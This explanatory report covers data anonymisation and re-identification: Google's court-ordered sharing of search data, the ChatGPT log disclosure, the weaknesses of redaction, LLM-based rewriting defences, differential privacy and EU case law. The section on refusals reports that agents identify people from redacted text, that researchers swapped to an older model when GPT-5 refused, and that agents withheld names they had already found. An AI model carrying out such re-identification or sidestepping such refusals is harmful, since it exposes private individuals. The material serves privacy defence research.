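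The regulators' chair, Talus (2026), sent the comments with a warning that they were not a general endorsement and that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

### Attempts to break the protection

Google told journalists in April that its security team took less than two hours to link queries processed under the draft rules to named users, in some cases along with sensitive details such as pregnancy. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reported that one of the company's leading privacy scientists repeated the two-hour figure to the Commission.

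The attack looks slower in the Commission's account. Google had a week of Irish search data, 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power, and it kept testing for at least two months. At some point in that work, it identified several people in under two hours. The examples were hand-picked worst cases, so they show that re-identification was possible but not how often it would succeed. In a week of searches from the whole European Economic Area, Google found about 2,400 queries containing a name and an exact address. However, it had not yet applied the 50-user filter, and some of the addresses may have been doctors' offices.

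The Commission also objected that no recipient would realistically put so much effort into an attack. This objection is less convincing, because AI companies that offer web search can apply for the data, and the largest have plenty of engineers and computing power.

Two experts hired by the Commission tested whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same person. AOL's search histories were so revealing in 2006 because they grouped each person's queries together. The experts had a language model group queries that seemed to belong together, and examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many of the model's groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Five cases are too few to show that such identifications are rare, even though they were the most sensitive ones.

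The experts' other experiment is more informative. Among 1,000 queries, the chance of correctly linking two on a similar topic was as low as 10 percent, and for unrelated queries it was close to that of a random guess. Nearly identical queries were much easier to link. The experts' report put the success rate for these at 20 percent in groups of 5,000, but Google noticed that the correct figure was about 50 percent. The mistake matters less than it seems because linking two nearly identical queries adds little to what either one reveals. Google also criticised the experts for concentrating on English queries made on the same day.

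Outsiders also doubted the draft. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned that weak anonymisation on this scale would probably enable persistent surveillance of people across Europe. Josep Pujol of Brave, a rival search engine that could benefit from the data, agreed that the draft did not protect users from re-identification, according to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*.

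### The order of July 2026

The Commission adopted its final order on 16 July. Desfontaines, its paid adviser on anonymisation, accepts in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that some of Google's experiments had revealed too much risk and led to changes. The table compares the two versions, drawing on PPC Land's review of the order and on *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, its review of Desfontaines's article.

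| | April draft | July order |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the user | map areas of at least 3 km² | regions of about 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Users who must share a location, language and device type | 50 | 1,000 |
| Time spent on results | six fixed bands | five bands based on how long users typically spend |

Google's two-hour claim therefore applies to a weaker version than the one its rivals will receive.

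The order also requires Google to remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, and to delete queries longer than 95 percent of those in the same language. For English, the limit is between 50 and 75 characters. Google may link up to three queries if the user was refining the same search. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000 people with the same location, language and device type.

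Those groups protect people less than the number suggests, because the queries and clicks within a group can differ. A colleague who saw someone type an unusual search could still find that person's record. But the colleague would learn only what the person clicked and perhaps two related queries, whereas AOL's logs would have shown months of searches.

Contracts are meant to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, may not link it to other data or try to identify anyone, and must delete it after 13 months. AI companies may use it to improve web search but not to train general-purpose models. An independent auditor checks each recipient before it gets the data, again within six months, and then every year.

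Google had argued that rivals would inevitably combine the records with their own logs, which cover many of the same people, and that nobody could reliably detect this. The separate environment makes this harder, but an audit can easily miss a single instance of matching by one employee.

### The criticism since July

Google has appealed the European Commission's order, saying it would force the company to share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

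Peter Craddock, a data lawyer in Brussels, accuses the EDPB of holding the Commission to a looser standard than the one in the EDPB's own July guidelines, and *Anonymisation, Two Ways* also describes a conflict between the two. The standards do differ. The Commission's adviser and his colleagues set out to prevent an attacker from finding a chosen person's searches, naming the author of a randomly chosen search, or identifying many users by fairly simple methods. Data with a few identifiable records would pass all three tests, but under the EDPB's guidelines an identification technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person. The Commission relies on the contracts to cover that difference. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The European Commission's Search Data Trust Fall* had already warned about the draft that the scheme works only if both the technical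 and the contractual protections hold.

DuckDuckGo, another rival search engine, instead complains that outside auditors will check the recipients but not the figures Google reports on its costs and filters (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). If Google deleted more queries than necessary, rivals might struggle to prove it.

Few of the people in this dispute are neutral. Google confirmed that it had paid several of those who responded to the Commission's consultation. Desfontaines worked for the Commission and once led Google's anonymisation consulting team. In August, while Google was arguing that search data is very hard to anonymise, it won an auction with a $10 million bid for de-identified data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines.

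Rivals could start receiving search data in early 2027. Until then, outsiders can't test the finished dataset.

### The ChatGPT logs

An American court has ordered OpenAI to disclose users' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that ended that September. In November she ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details.

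OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and wanted to hand over only the relevant ones. Wang declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. The judges considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because OpenAI would de-identify the logs and a protective order would restrict who could see them. They also noted that the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds.

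Sampling only part of the logs makes any given conversation less likely to be included, but it doesn't protect the people whose conversations are. Google has to break search histories into mostly separate queries, while the ChatGPT sample consists of complete conversations. A user may spend dozens of messages describing an illness or a dispute at work, and deleting the names leaves the story intact. In Ko and colleagues' small test on masked ChatGPT conversations, an agent named the author of one in 30. The rate is surely much lower in a random sample of the public, where there are far more candidates. But if one conversation in 100,000 were that revealing, the sample of 20 million would include 200 of them.

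The protective order makes it unlikely that anyone will try to identify those people. It also prevents independent researchers from checking how well OpenAI removed the identifying details.

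## Can data still be made safe to release?

Organisations that release text usually start by running it through software that masks names and numbers. Tools such as Microsoft's Presidio use fixed patterns to find phone numbers and email addresses, and a small trained model to find names, places and dates. Suppose a woman says this in a recorded interview:

"I'm Ruth Hale. I've run the lifeboat station at Porthgwyn since my brother Tom drowned in 2011, and before that I was the first woman to captain the island ferry. My number is 07700 900123."

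A tool that made no mistakes would return:

"I'm NAME. I've run the lifeboat station at PLACE since my brother NAME drowned in DATE, and before that I was the first woman to captain the island ferry. My number is PHONE."

Few people run a lifeboat station, and even fewer have also lost a brother to drowning. A local newspaper probably reported on the first woman to captain the ferry, so an agent with web access could find her name.

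### What redaction tools miss

Some revealing passages contain nothing that such a tool looks for. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

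The usual measure of these tools, the share of identifying passages they remove, can also mislead. In another example from the paper, a writer mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A tool that deletes either statement scores 50 percent, but the remaining one still reveals the writer's age.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead measured how many people an attacker could still identify from redacted text. They took 100 combinations of attributes from US census survey data and had GPT-4.1 write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meetings around them. Each text contained five indirect identifiers, such as occupation or date of birth, and most also contained a direct one, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then tried to recover these identifiers from the redacted texts. A person counted as identified if it recovered the direct identifier, or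 enough indirect ones to leave fewer than five matching Americans. The table shows the percentage identified.

| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with a short redaction prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |

The researchers chose people with rare combinations of attributes, so these rates don't apply to the general public. Azure did best on explicit details partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text. In a smaller test with details in standard form, Presidio left 48 percent of people identifiable in English but 88 percent in Spanish and 86 percent in Chinese.

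Wen and Li tested defences against agents that can search the web. They used 143 of their synthetic interviews, each already solved by at least one of 12 attacking configurations.

| Defence | Characters changed | Average success of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
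| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the names, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3 percent of the people. Adding false details halved the attackers' average success rate, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the data inaccurate and could lead an attacker to the wrong person.

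The model that marks risky passages was trained on records of what earlier attackers searched for. This approach seems more promising than masking names because it targets the details that attackers use. However, Wen and Li have not tested the model against attackers that played no part in its training.

### One model attacks, another rewrites

Staab and colleagues introduced a method that uses two language models to anonymize text. The first tries to infer details about the writer, such as age, location and occupation, and explains its reasoning. The second uses those inferences to rewrite the revealing passages in more general terms. Both steps repeat on the new version until the first model can infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

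Ruth Hale's statement might become "I've worked in emergency services since a death in my family, and before that I worked in transport." This version is much safer to release, but it is useless to a historian of women at sea.

Staab and colleagues tried the method on 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7 percent of the users' attributes from the original text and 66.3 percent after Azure had redacted it. The figure fell to 45.3 percent after three rounds of the new method and 41.6 percent after five. Five rounds of rewriting without the attacks protected people less than two rounds with them.

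The method removed precise facts better than vague ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred the right city in 1.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.6 percent after Azure's redaction, but it still got the country right 46.1 percent of the time. Fifty human raters would have accepted about 93 percent of the rewrites as replacements in an online conversation, compared with 37 percent of Azure's redacted versions. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

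Sending confidential text to an AI company for anonymisation discloses it to that company. An organisation can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. One such model, Llama 3.1 70B, did almost as well as GPT-4.

More basically, the method hides only what someone tells it to hide. Krčo and colleagues found that with a list of exactly the attributes in their test, it left 2 percent of people identifiable from details in standard form. With only five of those attributes, chosen at random, it left 44 percent identifiable. With Presidio's general-purpose list, it left 56 percent identifiable, which is worse than Presidio itself.

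### A defence against agents that search the web

An unusual laboratory method that leads to a published paper may help an agent identify a scientist more than the scientist's age and home town would. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system designed for this threat. It assumes that the attacker sees only the rewritten text but has a capable model and can search the web freely.

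AURA first runs an attack on the original text, in which an agent tries to name the speaker. A model then uses the evidence the agent finds to list what to hide. The list contains eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, plus others chosen for that speaker, such as their research area or the software they use.

Next, AURA runs the attack-and-rewrite cycle for up to five rounds. It then compares the result with the original to find which passages changed, and keeps the rest word for word. For the changed passages, a model writes four alternative sets of replacements, and other models assess how much each set reveals and how much useful content it loses. AURA picks the set that reveals least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least useful content.

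The paper illustrates the result with an invented speaker who runs a small prepared-food business and teaches cooking at a neighbourhood kitchen store. AURA rewrites this as a caterer who teaches cooking sessions. The older method reduces it to someone who works in services and teaches classes related to her field.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews. They had attacked all of them and kept those where they could verify that the agent had found a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. All 53 speakers were therefore identifiable in this sense before any further defence. After each defence, three models with web access tried again, and an attack counted as successful if any name a model proposed was right.

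To measure usefulness, the researchers listed facts about each speaker's background and facts about how the speaker used AI, then paired them up. A pair survived if a language model could still recover both facts from the rewritten interview.

| Defence | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4-mini | Named by Gemini-3-Flash | Pairs of facts that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
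| One detailed request to GPT-4.1 | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One short request to GPT-4.1 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, tailored list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, tailored list, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The tailored list accounts for most of the gain in privacy. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA protected people about as well as the older method, though it kept more of the content. So a publisher who wants the greater protection has to run an attack on each text before releasing it.

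Most of the lost content concerned who the speakers were. With the Qwen model, rewriting kept 97.5 percent of the facts about their use of AI but only 75 percent of the facts about their background. A researcher could still study how scientists use AI, but often wouldn't know what kind of scientist was speaking. Rewriting also introduced false information, which human raters found in about 13 percent of AURA's rewrites.

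These results are the best evidence so far that rewriting can work against agents, but they come from a small test. Even where an attacker named none of the 53 people, the true identification rate could be as high as 6.7 percent. The interviews were chosen because one attack had succeeded on them, so a second attack on the unedited text might also have missed a few. But the Qwen version wasn't merely tuned to the three attackers, because it used a fourth model to draw up its lists. All three attackers are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models in Wen and Li's tests, and Li and colleagues say that the results don't establish protection against future models.

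### Differential privacy in practice

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a release, is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. The strength of that guarantee depends on ε and on what counts as one person's data. The table gives some values from Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, and the census figure from *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025). The last column applies the formula used earlier for Jessie to an attacker who starts with a 10 percent suspicion.

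| Release | What the guarantee covers | ε | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's map of US broadband use | a user | 0.2 | 12% |
| Google's pandemic mobility reports | a user's activity on one day | 2.64 | 61% |
| Apple's emoji statistics | a user's activity on one day | 4 | 86% |
| Israel's synthetic birth records | a birth | 9.98 | 99.96% |
| 2020 US census, file on persons | a person | 17.14 | almost 100% |

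A daily privacy guarantee weakens with each additional day of data. Over 30 days, Google's daily figure of 2.64 could add up to about 79 (30 × 2.64), which guarantees almost no privacy.

These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them. In the Census Bureau's own experiment, the reconstruction attack did barely better than guessing once the noise used in 2020 was added. So a large ε can still stop a known attack, but it gives little assurance against unknown ones.

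A smaller ε means less accurate figures. For a single count, the typical error is about 1.4/ε. Suppose an office wants a total ε of 1 and each person appears in 100 of its published counts. If it divides the total equally, each count gets an ε of 0.01:

typical error = 1.4 / 0.01 = 140 people

An error of 140 hardly matters for a city of 500,000, but it makes the figure for a village of 300 useless.

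The Census Bureau avoided some of this conflict by adding no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). It did add noise to the detailed figures used to draw voting districts. Early tests alarmed many users, and Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method. The state later dropped the case, and map-makers across the country used the noisy figures, as Michigan Public reported. Before the 2026 ban on noise, the Bureau had decided to use it again for block populations in 2030, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*.

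No formula determines the right value of ε. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, calls its use a policy decision in Harvard SEAS's *Privacy goes public new database*. In 2018, she and her colleagues proposed a public register of real deployments so that organisations could compare their choices, and OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced one.

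### Differentially private text

Text is harder to protect than counts. One approach is to train a language model on private documents with differential privacy and publish the text it generates. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) finds that this gives the best synthetic text if there are enough private documents and computing power. This method can't anonymise a single interview, because the model has to learn from many documents. If the guarantee covers one document at ε = 1, a person who wrote 20 of them has only a weaker guarantee of ε = 20.

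Another method, private evolution, needs less computation because it doesn't train the language model on the private documents. The model generates sample texts, and the next batch is based on a count, with random noise added, of which samples most resemble those documents. The results can be poor. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that a program trained on such text scored only about 13 percent on macro-F1, the average F1 score across categories. One of the paper's two sets of private documents was a collection of conference reviews newer than any of the models it used, so the models can't have memorised them.

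Another approach replaces the words in a document with randomly chosen ones, favoring words that fit the context. Li and colleagues tested one such method, DP-MLM, on the same 53 interviews. At ε = 10, nobody could identify any of the speakers, but none of the pairs of facts survived. A sample of the output begins "compassion anderson hz vascular extant". At ε = 140, the text was readable in places and 59.3 percent of the pairs survived, but the three attackers named 8, 10 and 4 people. AURA with a tailored list preserved more of the pairs and let the attackers name fewer people.

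The mathematical guarantee contributed little to these results. The interviews were safe at ε = 10 because they were unintelligible. DP-MLM's ε applies to each word, so ε = 10 can add up to 1,000 over a 100-word passage.

### Controlling access instead

A data holder can also leave the data detailed and restrict who uses it. In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyse records on a computer that the holder controls, and staff check the results before releasing them. The analysis loses no accuracy, but the holder has to pay for the checks, and outsiders can't easily verify the findings. Wen and Li chose a similar solution for their synthetic interviews, which they have not published. They plan a hosted service where other researchers can run tests.

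Cutting such an environment off from the internet helps, but a model can still recognise people it remembers from training, as some models did in Wen and Li's tests.

Limits on queries serve a similar purpose for statistics. If a system added fresh noise to every answer, an analyst could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the typical error to a tenth. LinkedIn's system for marketers prevents this by giving the same answer to the same question all day, according to Ted. Each query has an ε of 0.15, and a monthly cap limits each analyst's total to 34.9. That total is too high for a strong guarantee, and analysts who pooled their answers could exceed it.

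For public posts, Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast programs can collect user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would make it harder to build a list of 89,000 candidates, but would do little to protect someone from a stalker who can read their posts in a browser.

Contracts can forbid re-identification, as those for Google's search data do. They deter companies that have something to lose and give the data holder grounds to sue, but they don't bind someone who steals the file.

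### Refusals by AI models

AI companies can train their models to refuse to identify people, and this sometimes works. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often declined to guess personal attributes. They used the older GPT-4.1 instead, and a real attacker could do the same.

Wen and Li tested a weaker safeguard by preceding the request with an instruction not to identify anyone. This reduced the average success rate in identifying people from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, more than any change to the text did. But the effect varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half of the people and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more successful at identifying people with the instruction than without it.

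A person can still be at risk when an agent withholds their name. In 37 percent of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already found it in its search results. In 58 percent, the agent described the person in some detail, which may be enough for someone else to identify them. A company that relies on refusals should therefore check what its agents look up as well as what they answer.

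Li reports that existing safeguards did not reliably prevent the attacks, as do Lermen and colleagues of their own. Many of the steps in identifying someone look like ordinary research, so a provider can't easily tell a stalker from a biographer. Providers can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, but they can't monitor how people use open-weight models. Refusals probably deter casual users more than determined ones.

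### A release can't be recalled

One day after Anthropic published its interviews, Li warned the company and suggested that it withdraw them and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic added a note to the dataset's description about the participants' original consent, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Withdrawing the interviews would have stopped new downloads, but not deleted the copies people already had.

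The risk to people in a published file can grow as new information about them appears and as models improve. In Wen and Li's tests, a model from July 2026 identified more than twice as many people by name as one from April 2025. Redaction and rewriting are especially vulnerable to this because a publisher can test them only against attacks available at the time. A differential privacy guarantee holds against any later model, but it offers little protection when ε is large.

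Repeated testing can at least show when a defence has stopped working. The publisher attacks a sample of the data with current models before release and repeats the test as new ones appear. The test should use several models, because their results differ. After Presidio's redaction, GPT-5.4-mini named 40 of the 53 scientists and other professionals in Li and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.1 named 26. It is better to retest when new models appear than at fixed intervals, because when Li and colleagues repeated some attacks with the same models two or three months later, the results differed only slightly more than those of two runs on the same day.

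A publisher's options after a bad result depend on how it shared the data. If the data is in a secure environment, the publisher can close access or remove the exposed records. If it releases new data every year, it can protect the next edition better. If anyone can download the file, the publisher can do little more than take down its own copy and warn the people concerned, if it still knows who they are.

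The size of the sample also limits what a good result can show. If attackers fail to identify any of 1,000 randomly chosen people, the true rate of identification could still be about 0.37 percent, or 370 people in a file of 100,000.

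## Where do courts and regulators now draw the line?

Under the GDPR, whether data is anonymous depends on whether someone could identify a person in it by means reasonably likely to be used. The regulation doesn't specify whose means count or how much effort is too much. The EU's Court of Justice has mostly answered these questions in three rulings, which the EDPB relied on in its draft guidelines.

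### From *Breyer* to *SRB*

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued his government because its websites recorded visitors' IP addresses. These were dynamic addresses, which an internet provider assigns anew for each connection, so only the provider knew which customer had used which address. In *Breyer* (2016) the Court held that such an address could still be personal data for the government, because data can be personal even when the organisation holding it lacks some of the information needed to identify someone, as long as it has a legal way to obtain the rest. German law appeared to offer one, since a website operator could ask the authorities after a cyberattack to get the customer's name from the provider.

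That is a low bar, since hardly any visitor attacks a website. But the Court also held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

*OC v Commission* (2024) involved clues that anyone could look up. The EU's anti-fraud office issued a press release about suspected fraud by a scientist it didn't name. The release said that she was young and Greek, that her father worked at the university hosting her project, and that the grant was worth about €1.1 million. A journalist worked out who she was and published her name. The General Court, the lower EU court, dismissed her claim, but the Court of Justice held that the press release contained personal data. As the EDPB explains, the release was meant for journalists, including investigative ones, so the test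 of whether she was identifiable had to take account of their research skills.

*OC* is the most relevant of the three rulings for text on the open web, because the journalist did by hand roughly what an AI agent does with a redacted interview.

The third ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), came out of the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors were owed compensation. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, the consultancy valuing the effects of the bank's resolution. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, a random 33-character code replaced each respondent's identity. The SRB also filtered and grouped the comments and removed duplicates, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether one person or several had made a given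 comment. Deloitte had no access to the registration data that linked the codes to people.

Some respondents complained that the SRB had never told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision. The EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor therefore didn't have to analyse the content, purpose or effect of each comment. The Court also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents the recipient from identifying the people, the data may be anonymous for the recipient while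 remaining personal for the sender. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people who would receive their comments. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the SRB could identify the people at that time.

The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands, and sent the case back to the General Court. The words of a comment may identify its author even if the code reveals nothing, so the ruling doesn't mean that removing the key is enough, although it is sometimes read that way. For example, if someone had written that he bought the bank's shares with money from selling the only bakery in his village, an agent could search for the baker without using the code.

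### Whose abilities count

The EDPB's draft update to its 2014 guidance was open for consultation until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, whoever anonymises data should start by identifying the people for whom it is supposed to be anonymous. If a hospital gives coded records to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's ability to identify patients. But if a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the retailer's ability to identify customers counts for both. A company therefore can't make its customer records anonymous by sending them to an AI provider that works under its instructions, even if the provider doesn't have the key linking the records to customers.

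Other people's skills can also matter. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify anyone but could easily hire someone who has it. The EDPB would treat hiring that person as a means the partner is reasonably likely to use.

The draft offers two ways to assess whether data is anonymous. The contextual approach follows the legal test, so the assessor considers what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do to identify people. But the assessor may not know about a rival's database and may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the assessor considers whether anyone with suitable information could identify the people, regardless of who holds that information, which errs towards treating data as personal.

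An organisation can combine the two approaches. Suppose a file of medical and demographic data resists every attack except one that requires additional medical records. The file fails under the simplified approach, but the organisation can then check whether anyone likely to get the file could also get those records. Outsiders can't use a failure under the simplified approach to prove that the organisation broke the law, because that approach may be stricter than the GDPR.

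### The three criteria

Both approaches treat data as anonymous if it meets the same three criteria. One criterion, No Inference, requires that the data not allow specific and meaningful inferences about a person.

Another criterion, No Record Isolation, requires that no unique combination of values in the data relates to a single individual. A record here means everything in the data known to concern the same person, even if spread over many rows. Detailed records rarely meet this criterion. For example, hardly any two Netflix subscribers rated the same films on the same dates, and no two people give the same interview.

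The No Linkage criterion concerns whether records can be matched with other data about the same people. Answers to an opinion survey may meet it if they include no demographic details and nobody has recorded the same opinions elsewhere. Measurements of a bodily state that varies over time may also meet it if many patients have similar values. Adding noise does not reliably meet the criterion, because some matching methods, such as the one used in the Netflix attack, tolerate errors.

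Data that fails a criterion may still be non-personal. If a record is unique, the assessor has to check whether someone could use it, alone or with linked data, to single out the person. If records can be linked to another dataset, the result depends on what that dataset adds. Matching the table of diagnoses with a file containing names would identify the patients directly. Matching it with a file that adds only a few harmless attributes would produce a larger dataset, which the assessor would then test against all three criteria again.

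The outcome for free text will usually depend on this further analysis, because almost any collection of interviews or medical notes contains unique records. The criteria are more useful for statistics, which can meet them without further analysis.

Italy's data protection authority has fined at least two health data companies, Thin in 2023 and IQVIA in 2026. Thin collected patient records from family doctors through software that replaced each patient's identity with a code. The authority held that the records weren't anonymous because the code still distinguished each patient from the others. It fined Thin €15,000.

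### Motive, law and contracts

The EDPB warns organisations against relying on the common argument that nobody would bother to re-identify their data. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and someone may identify a person by accident or under a court order. The assessor may still weigh what the information would be worth to an attacker against the cost and risk of obtaining it. Even information that isn't sensitive, such as a person's hobby, may be valuable to advertisers.

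The distinction matters more as attacks become cheaper, because curiosity is enough reason to spend a few dollars on an attack, while spending thousands is worthwhile only for a substantial reward.

The EU Court of Justice has repeatedly held that legally prohibited means of identifying someone don't count when deciding whether data is personal, if the prohibition makes their use unlikely in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts a general assumption that people obey the law, but evidence can rebut that assumption, for example if nobody enforces the ban, if the gains exceed the penalties, or if people have broken it in similar situations.

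The EDPB illustrates this with a media company that wants to share a file with a local authority. Someone could identify the people in the file only by combining it with information on the company's servers. The authority won't hack into those servers, so the file is anonymous for it. But the servers have outdated security, and criminals who have broken into them before could also intercept the file, which would be personal data for them. The company therefore decides to upgrade its security and test the file again.

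Here the EDPB goes somewhat beyond the rulings. It reasons that the earlier cases involved parties whom the law effectively restrained, so the Court never had to consider criminals or foreign intelligence agencies. This is a sensible reading, but the Court hasn't confirmed it, and the guidelines are still a draft.

The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition because the parties can change or ignore it, even though it binds them. It says a contract should only supplement technical protection, and its terms should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. The plan to share Google's search data is hard to reconcile with this standard because it leaves much of the remaining risk to contracts and audits.

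### A redacted interview before and after the agent

In paragraphs 92 and 93 of the draft, the EDPB notes that most known attack techniques already run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, so it doesn't generally regard the cost of running them as an obstacle. Finding the additional information is often harder, particularly when it is scattered over many sources. The EDPB expects AI to reduce that work, at least for public sources, which "may lead to significant increases in the means reasonably likely to be used".

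Suppose a research institute published 1,000 interviews with scientists in 2020, after removing names, employers and places. To name a speaker, someone had to read the transcript, work out the field and search through publications. Say this took five hours at $30 an hour and succeeded for one speaker in 20, which is close to the rate at which agents later named the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. An agent that costs $4 per attempt, the upper end of the range in Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News test, might have the same success rate:

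cost per name by hand = (5 × $30) / 0.05 = $3,000

cost per name with the agent = $4 / 0.05 = $80

In 2020 the institute could have argued that spending $3,000 and 100 hours to name each speaker was disproportionate, since most of the interviews had little value to anyone. The argument would have failed for an interview about a public scandal, because *OC* requires an assessor to consider journalists willing to do the work. It would also have failed for any speaker a quick search could identify.

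An attacker could run the whole file through the agent for $4,000 and name about 50 people. It would be hard to call about $80 per person and a little computer time disproportionate. Agents also produce wrong names, and the EDPB requires enough confidence in a result for someone to act on it, so the institute might object on that ground. But an attacker could focus on the answers the agent gave with high confidence, which were usually right for the best agents in Wen and Li's tests.

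The agent failed to identify 950 people, but the institute couldn't rely on that either, because the EDPB requires protection for everyone in the file. It could handle the identifiable interviews separately, but it would have to run the attack itself to find them.

The result would be different if the institute had kept the interviews in a secure environment without internet access and let only approved researchers read them. The agent would exist, but outsiders wouldn't have the interviews to give it. The EDPB would still expect the institute to consider leaks.

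None of the three rulings involved an AI agent, so a court might set a different threshold. The direction is fairly clear, though, because courts applying *Breyer* must consider time, cost and labour.

### When anonymous data becomes personal again

If the likelihood of identification becomes more than insignificant, the EDPB considers the data personal again and holds the controller accountable for any processing of it. In the example, the institute would need a legal basis to keep hosting the interviews and would have to respond to speakers who asked it to delete their transcripts. A university that had downloaded the file would have to assess its own position.

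No event marks when this happens, and the holder may not hear about a new model or leaked database that makes identification easy. The EDPB therefore recommends reassessing data periodically and allowing a safety margin from the start. Foreseeable technology also counts, so an institute that published such interviews today could hardly claim it hadn't foreseen agents.

A security breach can also change whether data counts as personal. If a company relied on keeping a key secret and someone steals the key, the company has to work out whether people are now identifiable and whether it must report the breach.

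The rule is likely to be weaker in practice than as written. A holder who believes a file is anonymous has little reason to keep testing it, and a test showing that it isn't creates new legal duties. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice but doesn't set a timetable. It also doesn't expect controllers to repeat assessments they made under the 2014 guidance, even though AI agents didn't exist then.

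### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the relative view of personal data to the GDPR's definition. Under its draft, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The draft would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain recipients.

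IAPP's opinion article *EU Digital Omnibus* found "not much new under the sun" in the change. That is fair for the part about the organisation's own abilities, which largely restates *SRB*, but less convincing for the part about later recipients. Under *Scania*, which concerned vehicle numbers, data can be indirectly personal for a company that passes it to someone able to identify the people in it. The Commission's wording would have weakened that rule. A firm without an agent could have treated redacted interviews as anonymous until it sold them to a firm with one.

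The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposal in a joint opinion. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they thought it would narrow the definition of personal data further than the case law does and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. They wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also argued that the Commission shouldn't decide through secondary rules what falls outside data protection law.

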